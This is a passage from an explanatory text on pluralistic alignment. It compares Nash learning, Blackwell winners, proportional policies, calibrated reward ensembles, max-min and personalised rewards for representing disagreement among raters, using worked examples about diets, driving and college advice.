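In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove that Nash learning produces the maximal lottery even when some people are indifferent, as long as those people choose at random. In a test designed around disagreement, they trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 artificial comparisons from each of three invented populations.

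| Population | Ordinary RLHF | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Two prefer red, green, blue; three prefer blue, red, green | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| The same people, without green | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| Three people whose preferences form a cycle | Always green | About 33% each |

In the last row, all three colours have equal support, so RLHF converged on green by chance. The experiment confirms that the theory holds for a trained language model, at least when every answer is a single word and the developers know the true preferences.

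Nash learning keeps disagreement only when there is a cycle or a tie. With two responses, the chatbot always gives the one with more support, even if that support is only 51%. In the college example, the response that mentions the grant wins 41.5% of comparisons even when users sometimes choose by mistake, so the chatbot would never give it.

In a cycle, the probabilities can still differ from the groups' sizes. Suppose five raters answer the piano question. One ranks the responses A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. B and C are each ranked first by 40% of raters, but the maximal lottery gives B 60% of the time and A and C 20% each. With three responses in a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin of victory between the other two. B gets the highest probability because C beats A by four votes to one.

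### Acceptable results on every criterion

Nash learning assumes that people judge a mixture of two policies by averaging their judgements of each. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, show how this can fail, using the example of self-driving cars. Policy A drives comfortably and Policy B drives fast, and 60% of people prefer A. If people averaged, a car that used each policy half the time would lose to A by 55% to 45%. But in the example, a majority prefers the mixed policy to both A and B, because it is tolerably fast and comfortable.

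Overall comparisons between A and B can't reveal this, so Bhatia and colleagues ask people to compare the policies on each criterion. Developers then choose a target set, the combinations of results they would accept. One target set in the paper requires a policy to win at least 40% of comparisons on both comfort and speed. Another requires at least 30% on each, with the two percentages adding up to at least 90%. The Blackwell winner, named after the game theorist David Blackwell, is the policy whose worst result against any rival comes closest to the target set.

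Suppose 80% of people find policy A more comfortable than policy B, and 80% find B faster. A wins only 20% of speed comparisons against B, so it misses both targets. An even mixture of the two wins 35% of speed comparisons against B and 35% of comfort comparisons against A. It meets the second target and misses the first by five points, and no policy can come closer to the first. Bhatia and colleagues prove that a suitable target set can reproduce the result of any weighted sum of the criteria, but that some Blackwell winners cannot be singled out by any choice of weights.

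The researchers designed five driving policies and had 50 people compare every pair in a simulator. People judged which policy was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash, and which they would rather ride with. Policy C won the overall comparisons. It also won under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried, including the participants' own importance ratings, which were almost equal for the five criteria.

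The researchers fixed two target sets before collecting the data, and each produced a mixed policy. The car drew one of the five policies at random every 18 time steps. The second mixture was 65% Policy E and 31% Policy C. In a second round with 41 people, 66% preferred it to Policy C alone. The first mixture lost to Policy C, which 71% preferred, and to Policy E, which 61% preferred.

The p-value for the successful mixture was 0.03. Correcting for the two mixtures tested would double it to 0.06, so this is suggestive evidence from a small study. The first mixture's failure also shows that the results depend heavily on the target set, and Bhatia and colleagues leave open how to choose a good one. Their method could also require a lot of data, since doubling the number of options quadruples the comparisons needed.

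The result may not apply to chatbots. A passenger in the mixed car experiences both driving styles, but a user who asks a chatbot one question gets only one answer, which may be unacceptable even if the chatbot's answers are fine on average. The idea suits long conversations better, because the same user sees many responses.

### Giving each view its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, address the problem of bare majorities directly. They group raters by their favourite response and require that

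probability of a response ÷ share of raters who rank it first ≥ α

If α is 1, a response that 49% of raters like best appears 49% of the time. A second requirement limits what a group can gain by misreporting. The probability that a group's favourite appears may not exceed the group's true share times a fixed fraction, plus a constant. The fraction and the constant add up to 1, so only a group that includes everybody could make its favourite appear every time. If the fraction is 0.8, a group of 30% can't push its favourite above 44% (0.8 × 30% + 20%).

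Drawing a rater at random and returning that rater's favourite response meets both requirements perfectly. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship. But it requires knowing what share of raters ranks each response first, and pairwise comparisons aren't always enough to determine this. Kim and colleagues therefore work out the range of shares compatible with the comparisons and build a policy from it.

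In a simple version of the idea, pairwise votes limit the share of raters who could rank a response first. Anyone who ranks it first must prefer it to every rival, so that share can't exceed the response's lowest vote share against any rival. In the piano example with five raters, these limits are 20% for A, 40% for B and 40% for C. They add up to 100%, as the shares must, so they are the exact shares, and a policy can use them as its probabilities of giving each response.

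In other cases the comparisons leave more doubt. If half the raters rank the responses B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, every vote is tied and all three limits are 50%. A policy based on these limits would give each response a third of the time, although no rater ranks A first.

Kim and colleagues report successful tests on recommendation tasks and language models. They also describe a setting that developers can use to shift the policy gradually towards the Condorcet winner if they want to give majority support more weight.

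This definition of proportionality depends only on first choices. In the diet example, a proportional policy gives the crash diet 60% of the time and the moderate plan 40%, and the fact that nobody ranks the moderate plan last makes no difference. The policy also gives fewer users their first choice than following the majority would, because it doesn't match the plan to the user. If users have the same preferences as the raters, the chance that a user gets their favourite is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, compared with 60% if everyone gets the crash diet.

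### Several reward models that match the split

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep several reward models, give each a weight and train a separate policy on each. They call this set, or ensemble, pairwise calibrated if for every pair of responses

total weight of reward models that prefer A to B = share of raters who prefer A to B

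For the diet question, two reward models are enough. One, weighted 60%, ranks the responses A, B, C, and the other, weighted 40%, ranks them B, C, A. Distributional preference learning, by contrast, gives each response a range of scores but doesn't show which high scores belong to the same outlook.

The method needs no information about who made which judgement. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt, but the paper proves that a small ensemble can come close. If each reward model copied the preferences of one randomly drawn rater, the average squared error would be at most 1 ÷ (4 × the number of models), so 25 models would typically miss the true split by no more than 10 percentage points. Developers can't copy raters' preferences directly, because each rater judges only a few pairs, so they add reward models to the ensemble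 one at a time, training each on the error that the earlier ones leave.

In the paper's experiments, these ensembles had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward model, and their members differed from one another. A single model is easy to beat on this measure because it is scored as if it predicted 100% support for one response in every pair. On a pair that splits raters 60 to 40, it is therefore wrong by at least 40 points. A harder test would compare the ensembles with the percentages that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts for each pair.

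A calibrated ensemble may also include members whose preferences no rater shares. In the example where every vote is tied, an ensemble with one member that ranks the responses A, B, C and another that ranks them C, B, A would match the votes perfectly, even though one of the two puts first a response that no rater puts first. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues accept this because comparisons that don't identify the rater can't reveal the true mixture of preferences.

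They also worry about extreme models in the ensemble that recommend things most people would reject. They measure how often a reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen rater, and prove that developers can remove the worst outliers without destroying the calibration. But the guarantee is loose. With one setting, an ensemble that was typically within 1 point of the true split could be up to 26 points off afterwards. A model that reflects a consistent minority view will also disagree with most raters, so a strict limit on disagreement could exclude the people the method was supposed to represent.

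A chatbot built on the finished ensemble can show answers from all the policies or combine them into one statement, which suits open questions such as debates about public policy. It can also pick the policy that best fits what the user has said they want. Or it can draw a policy at random according to the weights, which may help with stories and images, where chatbots tend to repeat themselves.

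### Raising the lowest group

If developers know which group each rater belongs to, they can fit a separate reward model to each group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) then trains one policy for all of them with the objective

lowest average reward of any group − β × penalty for moving away from the starting model

The idea comes from the egalitarian principle that society should do as much as possible for whoever is worst off. *MPO* (2025), which presents another way to combine several preferences, contrasts this objective with the more common weighted sum of rewards and says both have notable practical limitations.

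One difficulty is that the objective compares levels of reward between groups. In the college example, mentioning the grant lowers the reward for well-off users by 1 and raises it for low-income students by 10. If both groups start from 0, the lowest reward is 0 without the grant and −1 with it, so the policy leaves it out. If the well-off users start from 5 and the low-income students from 0, mentioning the grant raises the lowest reward from 0 to 4, so the policy includes it. Preference comparisons don't determine these starting points, because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Developers therefore have to decide which reward levels count as equal across groups, and that decision can determine the policy's answer.

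Group size doesn't affect the objective. This protects small groups, but it also lets a group of 1% determine the policy for everyone if its reward is the lowest. Kim and colleagues raise the more basic objection that developers often can't observe which group a rater belongs to. People in the same demographic group also disagree, so fitting one reward to each group still averages away the differences within it.

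Groups can still be useful. In Brodkey and colleagues' coffee experiment, which used simulated comparisons, training with guarantees for each group served the worst-off group better than ordinary Nash learning did.

### A separate reward for each user

Personalised rewards go further and treat every user as a group of one. A single person provides far too few judgements to train a whole reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that developers therefore train shared components, which might represent qualities such as detail or caution, and estimate only how much each user values them:

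reward for a user = sum over components of (user's weight × component score)

Farah cared mostly about safety and George mostly about helpfulness, so they preferred different responses. With personalised weights, each could get the response they preferred, and developers wouldn't have to compare Farah's gains with George's.

The diet example shows how the methods differ. The table assumes that users have the same preferences as the five raters and that there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The max-min row also assumes that each group values its first choice at 2, its second at 1 and its third at 0.

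| Method | Crash diet (A) | Moderate plan (B) | Users who get their first choice | Users who get their last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 0% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 100% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Proportional policy, or random draw from a calibrated ensemble | 60% | 40% | 52% | 24% |
| Max-min over the two groups | 33% | 67% | 47% | 13% |
| Personalised rewards | 60% | 40% | 100% | 0% |

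Personalised rewards and the proportional policy give the crash diet equally often, but personalised rewards give it to the people who want it. The last row is an ideal because it assumes the developers have estimated everybody's preferences correctly.

In Raj's 2026 test of individual calibration, adjusting for how each rater used the scale took about five ratings per person to be worthwhile. Learning what a person values is harder. A new user has given no ratings, so a personalised chatbot has to start from something like the pooled model or ask the user what they want.

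### What keeping disagreement costs

Most public datasets don't contain enough information for these methods. Developers need several raters for each pair to see how opinion splits, and more than one judgement from each rater to learn how individuals differ. According to results that Halpern and colleagues describe, two comparisons per rater are enough under some conditions to learn these individual differences. Collecting such data would cost more, and developers would have to record which rater made each judgement.

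Methods that reproduce the split of opinion among raters also reproduce the raters' mistakes. Suppose raters compare two answers about the dose of a medicine, and 30% choose the wrong dose because they misread the question. A proportional policy would give the wrong dose to 30% of users, while Nash learning and the pooled reward model would always give the right one. Whether to keep disagreement therefore depends on its cause. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that only a minority of the disputed pairs they examined involved an error in a response.

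Random variation also means that a person who asks the same question twice can get opposite advice. Few would object if the question was about the title of a poem, but with tax or medical questions, users might reasonably conclude that the chatbot doesn't know the answer. Showing several answers side by side avoids this and lets users choose, but it gives them more to read and doesn't work when the chatbot has to act on its answer.

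Personalised rewards can give each user consistent answers, but they may narrow what that user sees. Someone who prefers articles from one political side would get more of them, and their later ratings would seem to confirm the preference. Halpern and colleagues report calls to limit how far personalisation may go. A small ensemble is one such limit, because users choose between a few broad outlooks instead of each getting their own. No experiment described here followed users over time, so the size of this narrowing effect is unknown.

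A single pooled score doesn't guarantee variety either. Halpern and colleagues describe "preference collapse", in which strong optimisation concentrates the policy on a few high-scoring answers, even if the reward model rates many others almost as highly. Everyone may see the same narrow range of answers under a pooled reward model, whereas personalised rewards may give each person a different narrow range.

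Some questions need one answer for everybody because the answer affects people other than the user. If some users want instructions for making a poison, refusing only the users who prefer a refusal doesn't protect the people who could be poisoned. The 2025 paper on calibrated ensembles argues for several rewards where reasonable views differ, but accepts that people may share a standard for safety.

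Developers could therefore apply a common safety threshold first and keep disagreement only among the responses that pass. That works for the piano question, where all three responses are harmless. But for the diet question, two of the five raters consider the crash diet dangerous and three rank it first, so developers would still have to take a side on whether it passes before they could give anyone a choice.
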